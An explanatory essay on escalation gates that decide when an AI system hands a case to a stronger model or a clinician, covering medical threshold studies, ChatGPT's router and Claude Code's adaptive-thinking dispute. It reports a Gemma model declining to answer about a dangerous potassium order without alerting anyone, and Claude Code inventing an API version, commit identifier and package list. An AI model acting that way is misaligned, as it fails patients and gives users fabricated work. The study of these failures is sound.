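Some of Tev1's errors were systematic. It never chose "bone not resected", and it labelled the 532 reports where the surgeon had removed no bone as showing cancer-free bone. Its average probability on the bone question was 0.845, but it was right only half the time. Mallick and Roy argue that a threshold cannot catch such errors, which is probably too strong a claim for their strictest threshold, 0.95. Tev1 got about 550 bone answers wrong, but only about 195 errors of any sort remained at that threshold, so the gate must have escalated most of the bone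 errors. A gate at 0.8 could well have accepted many of them.

The most serious errors are too few to change average accuracy much. In 33 reports, cancer reached the edge of the removed tissue, which affects whether the patient needs more treatment. Tev1 identified 16 of these and GLM identified 31, so GLM could have corrected at least 15. The paper does not report how many of those 15 the gate would have escalated. If the gate had escalated none of them, average accuracy would have dropped by 0.05 percentage points.

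In other systems the model decides when to call a clinician. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on synthetic episodes such as messages from patients and calls to a nurse. When told to look for missing or conflicting information, the models failed to escalate between 32% and 97% of the cases that required a person under the researchers' policy. The best model got 97% of the complete, consistent episodes right. In one failure, a request to give a patient potassium relied on a morning potassium result of 3.1, but a newer result was 5.9. A Gemma model identified the danger but declined to answer, with 95% confidence, instead of alerting anyone.

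A gate based on stated confidence changed none of the models' decisions. Adding simple text rules for danger signs, contradictions and missing facts reduced misses to between 12% and 24%, but those rules depended on exact wording. They detected all 30 phrases the researchers wrote them for and none of 30 paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". One study author wrote all the reference decisions, so the rates measure agreement with that author's policy, not clinical correctness.

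A related problem affects Doctronic, a company whose AI system has let people in Utah renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines since January 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), company physicians check 250 requests per group of medicines before the renewals go out, then another 1,000 afterward. After that, the system calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. It completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Two reviewing physicians both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds about 13 of the renewals they had checked. If they checked only completed renewals, those 13 make up more than 2% of the completed total.

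Some of the medicines in Utah's AI prescription pilot require regular blood tests. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine noted that public documents don't show that the system can see the results, and wrote that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." No confidence threshold would fix this. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the state's medical board wants the pilot stopped.

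None of this work measures harm to patients. The pathology gate was simulated on old reports, and the nurse calls were invented. Doctronic says its service has caused no adverse events, but Utah was still reviewing the company's data in the autumn.

### A threshold based on cost

An operator without data on harm can still work out how strict a gate should be for an assumed level of harm. The starting point is Chow's 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that Chow's model assigns a cost to each wrong answer and each refusal, and that the best rule has the lowest expected total cost. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *H* the harm if it is, and *C* the cost of refusing to answer. The expected cost is *pH* for accepting the answer and *C* for refusing, so the system should refuse when *p* > *C*/*H*.

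Escalation differs from refusal because the slow path may get the answer wrong too. If it corrects a wrong answer with probability *q*, escalating costs *C* plus the harm from the errors that remain, *p*(1 − *q*)*H*. This is less than *pH* when

p × q × H > C.

The system should therefore escalate when the chance of error is above *C*/(*qH*). If the harm is 1,000 times the cost of escalating and the slow path fixes half the errors, the threshold is 1/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.2%. The next table gives the threshold for other assumptions.

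| Harm relative to the cost of escalating | Half of errors fixable | One in ten fixable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 40% | never escalate |
| 20 times | 10% | 50% |
| 100 times | 2% | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 0.2% | 1% |

The harm from a missed escalation varies by question, so a single threshold rarely suits a whole system. Overlooking a cancer at the edge of the removed tissue matters more than mistaking which edition of a staging manual the pathologist used. The harm also varies for a chatbot that routes messages showing distress to another model. The chance that escalation will help varies as well. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) describes a text classifier that learns to estimate when its own answer is probably wrong and a language model's is probably right, and passes on only those cases. On one dataset it sent 7% of cases to the language model, which got 89% of them right, compared with 83% of all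 cases. The combination did better than the classifier alone, even though the language model was weaker overall.

### Scores that are off by a few points

To apply a threshold of 0.2%, a gate has to distinguish answers that are 99.9% likely to be right from those that are 99.7% likely. Suppose it accepts 1,000 answers with a score of 99.8%, but only 97% of them are right. Thirty are wrong, and the slow path could have fixed 15 of those. When a miss counts as much as 1,000 escalations, the 15 misses count as much as 15,000 escalations, and the gate avoided only 1,000 by accepting the answers. A scoring error of less than three percentage points therefore leads to avoidable harm 15 times as large as the savings.

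Tev1's probabilities were off by 2.6 points on average, which is good calibration for most purposes but 13 times the threshold. About 1.1% of the answers with a probability of at least 0.95 were wrong. If escalation would fix half of those errors and a miss were 1,000 times as bad as an escalation, it would be better to escalate every answer in this group.

Stated confidence is often too coarse to express the threshold. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models rated their certainty out of 10 when answering questions about X-ray and scan reports. Grok rated 69% of its answers 10, and GPT-4o mini rated 84% of its answers 9. The ratings had almost no correlation with accuracy, at most 0.12. On such a scale, the only possible cut-off near 99.8% is to accept answers rated 10, whatever their true error rate. Repeated sampling misses errors that a model repeats. In *Answer Disagreement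 Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) recommend it for triage but "never as a certificate of correctness".

### Fifteen hundred cases without an error

An operator can measure the error rate of the accepted answers directly instead of relying on the scores. If the true rate were 0.2%, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent answers would be 0.998ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 1,500. So about 1,500 accepted answers, all correct, would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.2%. The same number without a missed escalation would show that the miss rate is below 0.2%, which is a looser standard when only some errors are fixable. A single error raises the required number to about 2,400.

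Good gates can easily fail this test. A gate with a true error rate of 0.1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 cases without an error. Someone also has to determine the right answer for every accepted case, which in medicine usually means paying experts to check answers that look fine. As with the guaranteed error rates of *ThinkJev*, the result holds only on average.

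None of the studies above is large enough to pass. A model that made no errors on the 500 exam questions would only have shown an error rate below 0.6%. The episodes from Zheng and colleagues are variations on 40 scenarios, 32 of them in the test set, and even a perfect record on 32 independent scenarios is compatible with a miss rate of almost 9%. In Utah, 1,250 reviewed renewals for one group of medicines, all without an error, would show an error rate below 0.24%. Tev1 made no mistakes on one pathology field, whether the cancer had grown around nerves, but its 1,113 correct answers only show an error rate below 0.27%.

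Rare findings make the problem much worse. Cancer reached the edge of the tissue in 3% of the pathology reports, so collecting 1,500 such cases would take about 50,000 reports.

### The cost of escalating everything

If no gate's accepted answers can be shown to meet the limit, the formula seems to favour escalating everything. But Yang and Wu note that needless deferral can delay care and add to clinicians' work. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the text rules escalated between 7% and 17% of the episodes that did not need it, in one case because "arm" and "numb" appeared inside the words "pharmacy, lot number". Frequent false alarms like this can lead clinicians to ignore the real ones.

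The formula already covers part of the objection, since *C* should include the delay and the reviewer's time. If these raise *C* until the harm is only 20 times as large, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 10%. But the formula treats *q* as fixed, and a reviewer with too many cases will probably catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose 1,000 cases contain 20 errors, and a gate escalates 300 cases that include 16 of them. A clinician who corrects 80% of those 16 fixes about 13, which leaves about 7 patients with a wrong answer. If all 1,000 cases are escalated and the clinician, with less than a third of the time for each, corrects only half of the errors, 10 patients are left with a wrong answer.

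The slow path can also make a right answer wrong. If it does so with probability *b*, the rule becomes

p × q − (1 − p) × b > C/H,

which is the rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues with the cost measured in units of harm. At a harm of 1,000 times the cost, with half of errors fixable, a slow path that spoils one right answer in 1,000 doubles the threshold to 0.4%. One that spoils 4%, a lower share than in the Lewis-Lim experiments, raises it to 7.6%. A very strict gate therefore makes sense only if the slow path almost never spoils a right answer.

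The objection is weak when a miss could injure someone and the second model takes only a few seconds and rarely overturns right answers. It is much stronger when the slow path is a person, though even then a cautious threshold can be worth its false alarms. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model mistakenly rated fewer patients as low-risk for a dangerous complication of bleeding in the brain than intensive care specialists did. The model was no better at distinguishing patients who would develop the complication from those who wouldn't. It made fewer of these mistakes because it rated fewer patients as low-risk overall, and many of the patients it didn't rate as low-risk never developed the complication.

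Sending whole reports to a reviewer would save almost nothing, because at any threshold from 0.8 upwards, at least 89% of the pathology reports had at least one answer that needed escalating. Mallick and Roy recommend escalating single answers instead, and letting the fast model answer only the fields on which it has proved accurate. Clinicians would then check findings that affect treatment if the models disagree or the probability is low, along with any report whose answers contradict each other.

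## The model router in ChatGPT

The best-known gate between a fast model and a reasoning model was the router OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. It chose between a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists four factors in that choice: the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and explicit intent, such as a user writing "think hard about this".

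All four are available before either model has written a word. The router therefore had no confidence score to use, and a shaky answer from the fast model did not trigger reasoning. The router could easily have sent the altered riddle about two pounds of feathers to the fast model, since the riddle is short and familiar and needs no tools.

OpenAI trained the router continuously on three signals: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and "measured correctness". When a user notices a bad fast answer and switches to the reasoning model, the router in effect gets a labeled example of a missed escalation. But a user who believes the wrong answer doesn't switch and may even prefer it, so the first two signals leave out many of the missed escalations that matter most. Correctness measurements could fill that gap, but OpenAI did not explain how it measured correctness or on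 which questions.

Even a correctly escalated question could get a weaker reasoner. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" versions of both models took over.

### Error rates at launch

OpenAI's launch figures give a rough idea of how much a missed escalation mattered. They no longer describe the current product, since OpenAI retired both models from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

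| | Fast model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (difficult health conversations), score | 25.5% | 46.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, no web access), right | 46% | 55% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 47% | 40% |
| Unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The health scores are percentages of the points available under a grading scheme, so the gap of almost 21 points is not a count of wrong answers. It is still much larger than the gap on SimpleQA, where reasoning on every question would have reduced wrong answers from 47 to 40 in 100. This difference is consistent with the idea that reasoning helps a model weigh the details of a case but seldom supplies a missing fact. ChatGPT could search the web by default, so its users probably saw fewer factual errors than the SimpleQA results suggest.

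The last row covers prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. The fast model gave unsafe replies to them about 13 times as often, so the choice of model also affected how well ChatGPT resisted misuse.

OpenAI also tested both models on prompts that resembled real conversations. The fast model gave 44% fewer responses with a major factual error than GPT-4o, and the reasoning model gave 78% fewer than o3. Those percentages have different baselines, so they don't show how much the error rates of the two GPT-5 models differed. None of these results show how many escalations the router missed, because OpenAI tested each model separately.

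### Launch day

Users soon began posting simple mistakes that GPT-5 had made in math and geography, as Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* reported. On August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "autoswitcher" had broken the day before and been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that OpenAI was changing how the router's "decision boundary" worked.

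The outage and the boundary were separate problems. During the outage, questions that needed the reasoning model did not reach it. If the gate failed completely in the thousand-question example from the first section, missed escalations would rise from 40 to 150 and accuracy would fall from 90.5% to 80%. Repairing the gate would restore both figures at once. A badly placed boundary does less damage at any moment, because it affects only the questions near it, but the damage continues until someone moves it. Altman said the changes should help users "get the right model more often". It is unclear from this whether the router had been escalating too few questions or just the wrong ones.

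When the router stops working and sends every question to the fast model, no request fails, so wrong answers trigger no error message. The router was meant to send most questions to that model anyway. Users still get fluent answers, often sooner, and the operator sees shorter waits and lower costs.

*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the software founder Anand Chowdhary on routing: "When it whiffs, it feels broken." Outsiders could only guess at the cause of a bad answer. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman he suspected that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, though he could not confirm it.

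The share of questions escalated would reveal such an outage, because it would drop to almost zero. TrueFoundry, a company that sells a router, counts every decision and labels it with both the tier the router chose and the tier that was used. An operator can also choose a different default. When the classifier in TrueFoundry's product fails, the router falls back to a simple rule or a fixed tier, according to TrueFoundry's *Auto Routing*. If that fixed tier is the strongest model, an outage visibly raises the bill instead of lowering accuracy. At ChatGPT's scale, that default might also overload the reasoning model, which is a fair reason to default to the fast one.

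Thinking time can also drop unnoticed without a router. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened the thinking time of two settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally shortened that of a third, Extended. People who chose Extended got less reasoning than before for 25 days, until OpenAI restored the setting on February 4.

OpenAI's first remedy, soon after launch, was to add manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes alongside "Auto", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Altman expected most people to want Auto.

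### Conversations that show distress

In September 2025, OpenAI also began using the router for sensitive or emotional conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison that the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. The switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model only if the user asked. The reason to escalate was that a poor reply could cause harm, even if the question was easy.

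A miss in this system is a message from someone in acute distress that the router fails to recognise. Neither Turley's statement nor the release notes give a detection rate or false-alarm rate, so the size of the problem is unknown. It is also hard to measure, because people in distress often don't say so plainly and the router's decision could depend on a single message.

OpenAI changed this arrangement within weeks. On October 3, it announced that its updated fast model, GPT-5 Instant, performed as well as the reasoning model on these conversations, and that the router would send them to Instant to provide help more quickly. If the two models really were equally good, the reasoning model no longer gave better answers, so there were no more missed escalations of this kind. The router still had to recognise these conversations when people had selected an older model, because any message it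 missed would stay with that model.

In December, OpenAI stopped routing conversations that showed distress for users on the Free plan and on Go, a $5 subscription. It had already stopped sending these conversations to a reasoning model in October, so press reports that users had lost a safety feature that sent them to better-equipped models described the original design. OpenAI justified the December change by saying that the newer GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. A benchmark can measure how well a model replies to distress that is evident in the prompt, but not how the whole product handles a long conversation in which the signs are scattered.

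### Automatic switching ends for free users

The distress routing ended because OpenAI removed the whole router from those two plans. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the December 11, 2025 release note, which said that Free users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default "to maximize choice" and could still select Thinking from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

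Shortly after GPT-5 launched, Altman said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, measure how much more reasoning people received, but not how often it improved the answer. Removing the router presumably reversed much of the rise among free users.

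OpenAI told WIRED that Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved. A source told WIRED that reasoning could take minutes and that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, an account The Decoder repeats. The Decoder and Gizmodo also cite cost as a factor.

These reasons are compatible, and they all concern the cost of escalating. In the formula from the previous section, *C* includes waiting time and computing. OpenAI can measure both, along with the number of users it loses. The harm from a missed escalation, *H*, falls mostly on the user, who may never notice it. A company that sets its threshold by the costs it can measure will therefore tend to escalate too little.

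After the change, free users had to decide which questions needed reasoning. The Decoder notes that most users don't know ChatGPT has models with different abilities, and that those who do often can't tell which one suits a question. The figure of under 1% from before the router suggests that few free users will choose reasoning manually, although usage limits may also have kept that figure low.

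### Switching in late 2026

By late October 2026, users controlled most of the switching. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus subscribers choose between Instant, Medium and High, and more expensive plans add Extra High and Pro. Free and Go users can press a "Think" button for harder questions. Business customers also have a "Higher intelligence" setting, which controls whether ChatGPT automatically uses additional thinking while Instant is selected. ChatGPT may also switch models when a user reaches a usage limit, regardless of how hard the question is.

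The Think button only makes the same small model, Luna, reason for longer, whereas the old router could pass a question to a stronger model. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* criticised this when OpenAI introduced the button, and OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than the previous free default. In OpenAI's tests on finance, medicine and law, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 62% fewer responses with at least one factual error than that older default, and Sol, the stronger model for paying users, gave 68% fewer. Luna therefore gave about a fifth more faulty responses than Sol (38% of the older default's rate, compared with 32%).

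Free users have since begun moving to GPT-6 Luna, according to the October 7 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, although the help page still listed the older Luna. The same entry describes a change that makes the fast and slow paths less distinct. GPT-6 can begin to answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and add more findings later. This shortens the wait that drove users away, but users may act on the first lines before the model has finished the reasoning that might correct them.

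### A router that scores stakes

While OpenAI was giving the choice back to its users, other companies were adopting routers to lower their bills. Businesses reported saving up to 30% on the cost of running models, according to Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare introduced its own router on September 30 in *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026). A classifier reads each request, and the router weighs each model's expected output quality against its price.

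The classifier scores complexity, ambiguity, dependence on context, and stakes, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). Scoring stakes makes sense under the cost rule, because greater possible harm justifies escalation at a lower chance of error. A simple request to delete customer records could then go to a strong model even though a weak one would probably handle it correctly.

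On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5, but its success rate was ten percentage points lower. So on at least one task in ten, Opus succeeded where the router's choice failed. The result doesn't show whether the stakes score works, because every failure counts equally in a success rate. To test that, Cloudflare would have to compare the misses on high-stakes tasks with those on trivial ones.

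InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned whether the router can keep track of stakes through a long agent session. The network provider WiLine gives the example of a user who replies "yes" when asked to approve a major change to a company's software. A router that reads only this message would classify it as trivial and send it to the smallest model, and the logs would show nothing unusual. A score for context dependence might flag the "yes", but only if the router also checks the earlier messages to find out what the user is approving.

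One remedy is to give the classifier more of the conversation. In a test by LiteLLM, which also makes a router, reading the last three user messages instead of one raised the number of completed programming tasks from 14 to 16 out of 21, and the cost from $12.86 to $18.58. Using a better classifier that read only one message also resulted in 16 completed tasks, for $14.34. Differences of two tasks could easily be due to chance.

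Under TrueFoundry's simpler rule, a conversation can move up to a stronger model but never back down. The stronger model therefore handles the "yes" if an earlier message was hard enough to trigger it. But one difficult question makes every later message more expensive, and the rule doesn't help if the router failed to detect the stakes.

### Routers and work other than coding

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about the use of AI, criticised routers for underrating tasks that don't involve code. He offered this as an observation. The criticism is plausible because a request for advice on a difficult negotiation can be two plain sentences long, while a programming request often contains error messages and technical terms that look complex.

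Wang, White and colleagues (2026) came closest to a test in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*. They ran six commercial routers in 14 configurations on 800 questions and tasks from eight categories, including coding, mathematics, office work and general knowledge. None was more accurate than a random choice between two good models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, at the same average cost. The worst was 10.5 points less accurate. This was still true when the random choice was limited to models that each router could also use.

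The routers' choices were only weakly related to a question's difficulty, which the researchers defined as the share of 26 models that failed it. They measured this relation with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which compares pairs of questions that differ both in difficulty and in the strength of the chosen model. Gamma is 1 if the harder question always gets the stronger model and 0 if there is no relation. The highest gamma for any configuration was 0.18, which means the harder question got the stronger model in 59% of that configuration's pairs.

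A low gamma doesn't by itself show that a router misses fixable errors, because the hardest questions often defeat both models. Wang and colleagues use a standard formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability σ(θ − *d*), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The expected gain from escalating is

σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d),

where θ₁ is the stronger model's ability and θ₂ the weaker one's. With abilities of 2 and 0, the gain is 46 points at a difficulty of 1 but only 4 points at a difficulty of 5 or −3. In their data, escalating the hardest fifth of questions gave an accuracy 6.3 points lower than escalating the next hardest fifth. The comparison with random choice is therefore the more serious evidence against the routers. It has a limit too, since Gemini trailed Opus by only 1.6 points overall, which left any router few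 errors to fix.

Two other findings are relevant to Mollick's criticism. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from one source to the same model, regardless of difficulty. Such a router could easily underestimate the difficulty of a whole category of work. Five configurations also tended to send questions with longer answers to cheaper models, although those questions were usually harder. This saves money because long answers from expensive models cost the most, but it would put requests for long reports or plans at a disadvantage.

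LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* is more favourable to a router that matched questions by meaning, which did significantly better than a shuffled control with the same costs. A router that scored complexity with fixed rules did not do significantly better than its control. At savings of about 58%, the meaning-based router got 82 of 90 checkable answers right and the rule-based one got 71. However, Wang and colleagues warn that a router can do well on a mixture of test sets just by recognising which set a question came from, and may then fail on new kinds of request.

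This evidence doesn't settle whether routers escalate coding tasks more readily than other work. Wang and colleagues did not test ChatGPT's router, and most of their tasks had answers that a program could check, unlike much of the work that people bring to a chatbot. A direct test would compare how often a router escalates coding and non-coding tasks on which the stronger model helps equally. In OpenAI's launch figures, reasoning nearly doubled GPT-5's score on difficult health conversations, so answers can be much worse when a router underestimates how much non-coding work would benefit from reasoning.

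## Adaptive thinking in Claude Code

Unlike ChatGPT, where a separate router chose the model, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code lets the model itself decide on each request whether to reason before it acts, and for how long. Anthropic calls this *adaptive thinking*. A single coding task involves many such decisions. After the user asks for a change, the model calls a tool to open a file or run a test, and the tool's output goes back to the model as a new request. The model then calls another tool or stops.

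The user can shift these decisions with the effort setting. According to AWS, Claude almost always reasons when effort is set to high, but Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance" and warns that not even the highest level, "max", guarantees reasoning on every request. The first request after a user's message usually gets most of the reasoning, and later requests that only process a tool's output may get none. Reasoning per request also tends to decrease as a conversation gets longer.

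### A gate with no score to inspect

Adaptive thinking gives no confidence score, so an operator cannot work out afterwards which requests a stricter threshold would have escalated, as Burleigh could with the student conversations. Two requests answered without reasoning look the same even if the model came close to reasoning on one of them.

Rerunning the work at a higher effort level does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because effort also affects how many files Claude reads and how much it verifies, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. A better result may come from the extra checking.

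An auditor can at least find the requests on which the model skipped reasoning, because the responses contain no reasoning block and the API now reports the number of reasoning tokens. If a response has a reasoning block with its text hidden, the model did reason. Responses with a count of zero are the ones this system accepted without escalating, and an auditor can search them for missed escalations.

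### February to April 2026

The dates matter in this case because several changes overlapped.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 9 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default, along with a new model, Opus 4.6 |
| March 3 or 4 | Anthropic lowers the default effort from high to medium |
| March 5–12 | Readable reasoning disappears from the session files behind Laurenzo's analysis |
| March 26 | A bug starts deleting earlier reasoning from some resumed sessions |
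| Early April | Stella Laurenzo's analysis draws wide attention, and Boris Cherny replies |
| April 7 | Anthropic restores the higher default effort |
| April 10 | Anthropic fixes the bug |
| April 16 | Anthropic adds length limits to Claude Code's standing instructions |
| April 20 | Anthropic removes the length limits |
| April 23 | Anthropic publishes its postmortem |

Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files on GitHub. The engineer Ben Vanik had Claude Opus 4.6 write the report from his own logs, and the full text is in benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The model read 6.6 files for every edit between January 30 and February 12, and 2.0 between March 8 and 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

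Vanik also estimated the length of the model's reasoning, even where Claude Code hid the text. Each reasoning block carries a signature, and across 7,146 blocks with visible text, the signature's length correlated with the reasoning's length at 0.97. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month.

Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the text only changed the display and had probably misled the analysis. He pointed to adaptive thinking and the lower default effort to explain the earlier drop in reasoning, and suggested setting effort to high. According to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a blog post on the dispute, Laurenzo answered that her team had already been using max effort, which had not helped.

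Cherny's explanation does not fit the dates well. The estimated drop came before Claude Code began hiding the text and the default effort changed in March. Of the changes he listed, only adaptive thinking came early enough, and it arrived with a new model.

But the analysis has weaknesses. Its percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the good period, compared with about 15,000 between March 8 and 23. The largest weekly fall in files read per edit, from 21.8 to 6.3, happened before February 9, so adaptive thinking cannot have caused it. Vanik also ran one to three sessions at once in February, but more than five, sometimes more than ten, across ten projects in March. The March work might have needed a different amount of reading.

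### Three invented details

A Hacker News user then gave Cherny access to five sessions that had gone badly. Every request in them had used high effort, so the lower default did not cause the failures. In his second reply, Cherny listed three things the model had invented: a Stripe API version number, the end of a commit identifier (the string that names a saved version of code), and a list of Linux packages. He wrote that the turns with these inventions "had zero reasoning emitted", while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

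He concluded that adaptive thinking seemed to be giving some turns too little reasoning, and said he was investigating with the model team. In the meantime, users could set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_ADAPTIVE_THINKING=1` to give the model a fixed reasoning budget instead of letting it decide turn by turn. If he was right, these were missed escalations by a gate inside the model, even though the user had already chosen a setting that should have made them rare.

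Cherny did not describe what the invented details led to, but a coding agent can easily build on one. Suppose the model invents the last characters of a commit identifier and writes the result into a configuration file. Ten steps later, it opens the file to write installation instructions, treats the identifier as established, and copies it into the instructions and a test script. When a download fails, the model may look for a network fault, and someone has to correct three files instead of one.

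An invented package name is less dangerous if the installer rejects it immediately. A real but wrong API version could pass the tests and change how payments work weeks later. The agent could keep making progress in either case, so triggers that detect a stuck agent, like those in the Doom experiment, could miss the error.

Skipping reasoning can also make a guessed value harder to catch later. Claude Code normally keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it took each step, but a turn without reasoning leaves no record that the value was a guess. When a later step reads the value back, the model is mostly processing a tool's output, which is when it is most likely to skip reasoning again. A person watching the session might notice, but one Reddit user, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, warned that in automated pipelines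 such drops in quality are "silent until 3 tasks downstream".

### How much five transcripts can prove

Cherny's finding is suggestive, but he did not report how many turns without reasoning were correct. Vanik's data suggest there could have been many such turns. In March alone, the model handled about 70,000 requests on his four main projects, excluding those from helper agents. The analysis found 17,871 reasoning blocks over the whole two months. If the two counts cover the same sessions, the model did no reasoning on at least three quarters of those requests.

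If the same was true of the five transcripts, and Cherny's "turns" were single requests, all three invented details would fall on turns without reasoning 0.75³, or 42%, of the time even if reasoning had no effect on errors. If the model had skipped reasoning on only a fifth of the turns, the figure would be 0.8%, and the pattern would be much harder to attribute to chance. Without the number of turns of each kind, we can't tell whether the finding is strong evidence or almost none.

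The turns may also have differed in what they required. The model has to look up a version number or commit identifier, and it may have reasoned deeply on other kinds of problem, such as planning a change. A fair comparison would match turns that needed similar facts. On those turns, reasoning could have helped by prompting the model to run a command that finds the fact. Cherny's account also leaves out turns with only a little reasoning, so we can't tell from it whether that amount would have been enough.

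The user had chosen these sessions because they went wrong, and the bug that deleted earlier reasoning was active at the time. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the bug could have deleted the model's record of something it had already looked up.

Users reported conflicting results with the workaround. One wrote that it made a huge difference. The user who had supplied the transcripts turned it on and soon posted three more bad sessions, including one where the model again made up an answer without doing any research. If the setting worked as intended in those sessions, too little reasoning was not the only cause. Neither user ran the same task with and without the workaround, so these reports don't establish the cause either.

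Some of these errors could still plausibly be missed escalations. Looking up a version number takes one command, and a model that stopped to consider where the number came from would probably run it. Nobody has published a comparison that shows how often such errors are missed escalations.

### What the postmortem covers

In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the postmortem of April 23, the company traced the complaints to three changes.

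The first was the lower default effort. Anthropic had made the change because, at high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. It now called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

The second was the March 26 bug. Anthropic had meant to make sessions cheaper to resume after more than an hour by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the program deleted it on every later turn, so the model increasingly worked without a record of why it had taken its earlier actions.

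The third was the instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final reply. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality on one evaluation.

Under-allocated reasoning is not among the three. The lower default is related, since it made the model reason less, but it cannot explain errors in sessions already at high effort. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking or what the model team found in Cherny's transcripts.

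The three causes also explain little of what Laurenzo found, because the dates do not match. InfoQ judged that the symptoms she reported "align closely" with the causes, but her data end on April 1, before the third change and only six days after the second. The number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first change.

The two accounts also differ on motive. Vanik's report suggests that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its computers were busy. Its figures support this only weakly, since after March 8 the estimated reasoning was about 18% shorter outside working hours than during them. Anthropic denied that the changes were related to a shortage of computing power, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

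Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic told users about the change. *The Claude Code Nerf* says that it did not. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Cherny said a dialog in the program had announced the lower effort, and that a spokesperson pointed to the changelog. Some users missed both and learned of the change only after their results got worse.

### Why internal tests missed the problems

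Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the reported problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Tests of medium effort had shown only slightly lower intelligence on most tasks, but it could still have caused a large loss on a few difficult ones.

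The bug was harder to find, and Anthropic took more than a week to identify its cause. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, an internal experiment with message queues interfered with attempts to reproduce it, and a change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Sessions left idle that long, which Anthropic called a corner case, are routine for some users. The software developer Simon Willison had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he sent more prompts in them than in new sessions (Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

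*The Claude Code Nerf* reports that an outside benchmark that tested Claude Code daily also showed nothing unusual around the time of Laurenzo's post. A benchmark that counts completed tasks can miss a decline if the model makes more mistakes but fixes them before finishing. Those fixes still use the user's time and tokens.

Anthropic promised that more employees would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would test every change to the standing instructions on each model. Changes that might reduce quality would go out gradually, after a longer trial and a broader set of tests. These steps should catch problems like the three in the postmortem, but they would miss turns where the model should have reasoned but didn't, unless the tests include such turns and someone checks the details in the output.

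### The setting in current models

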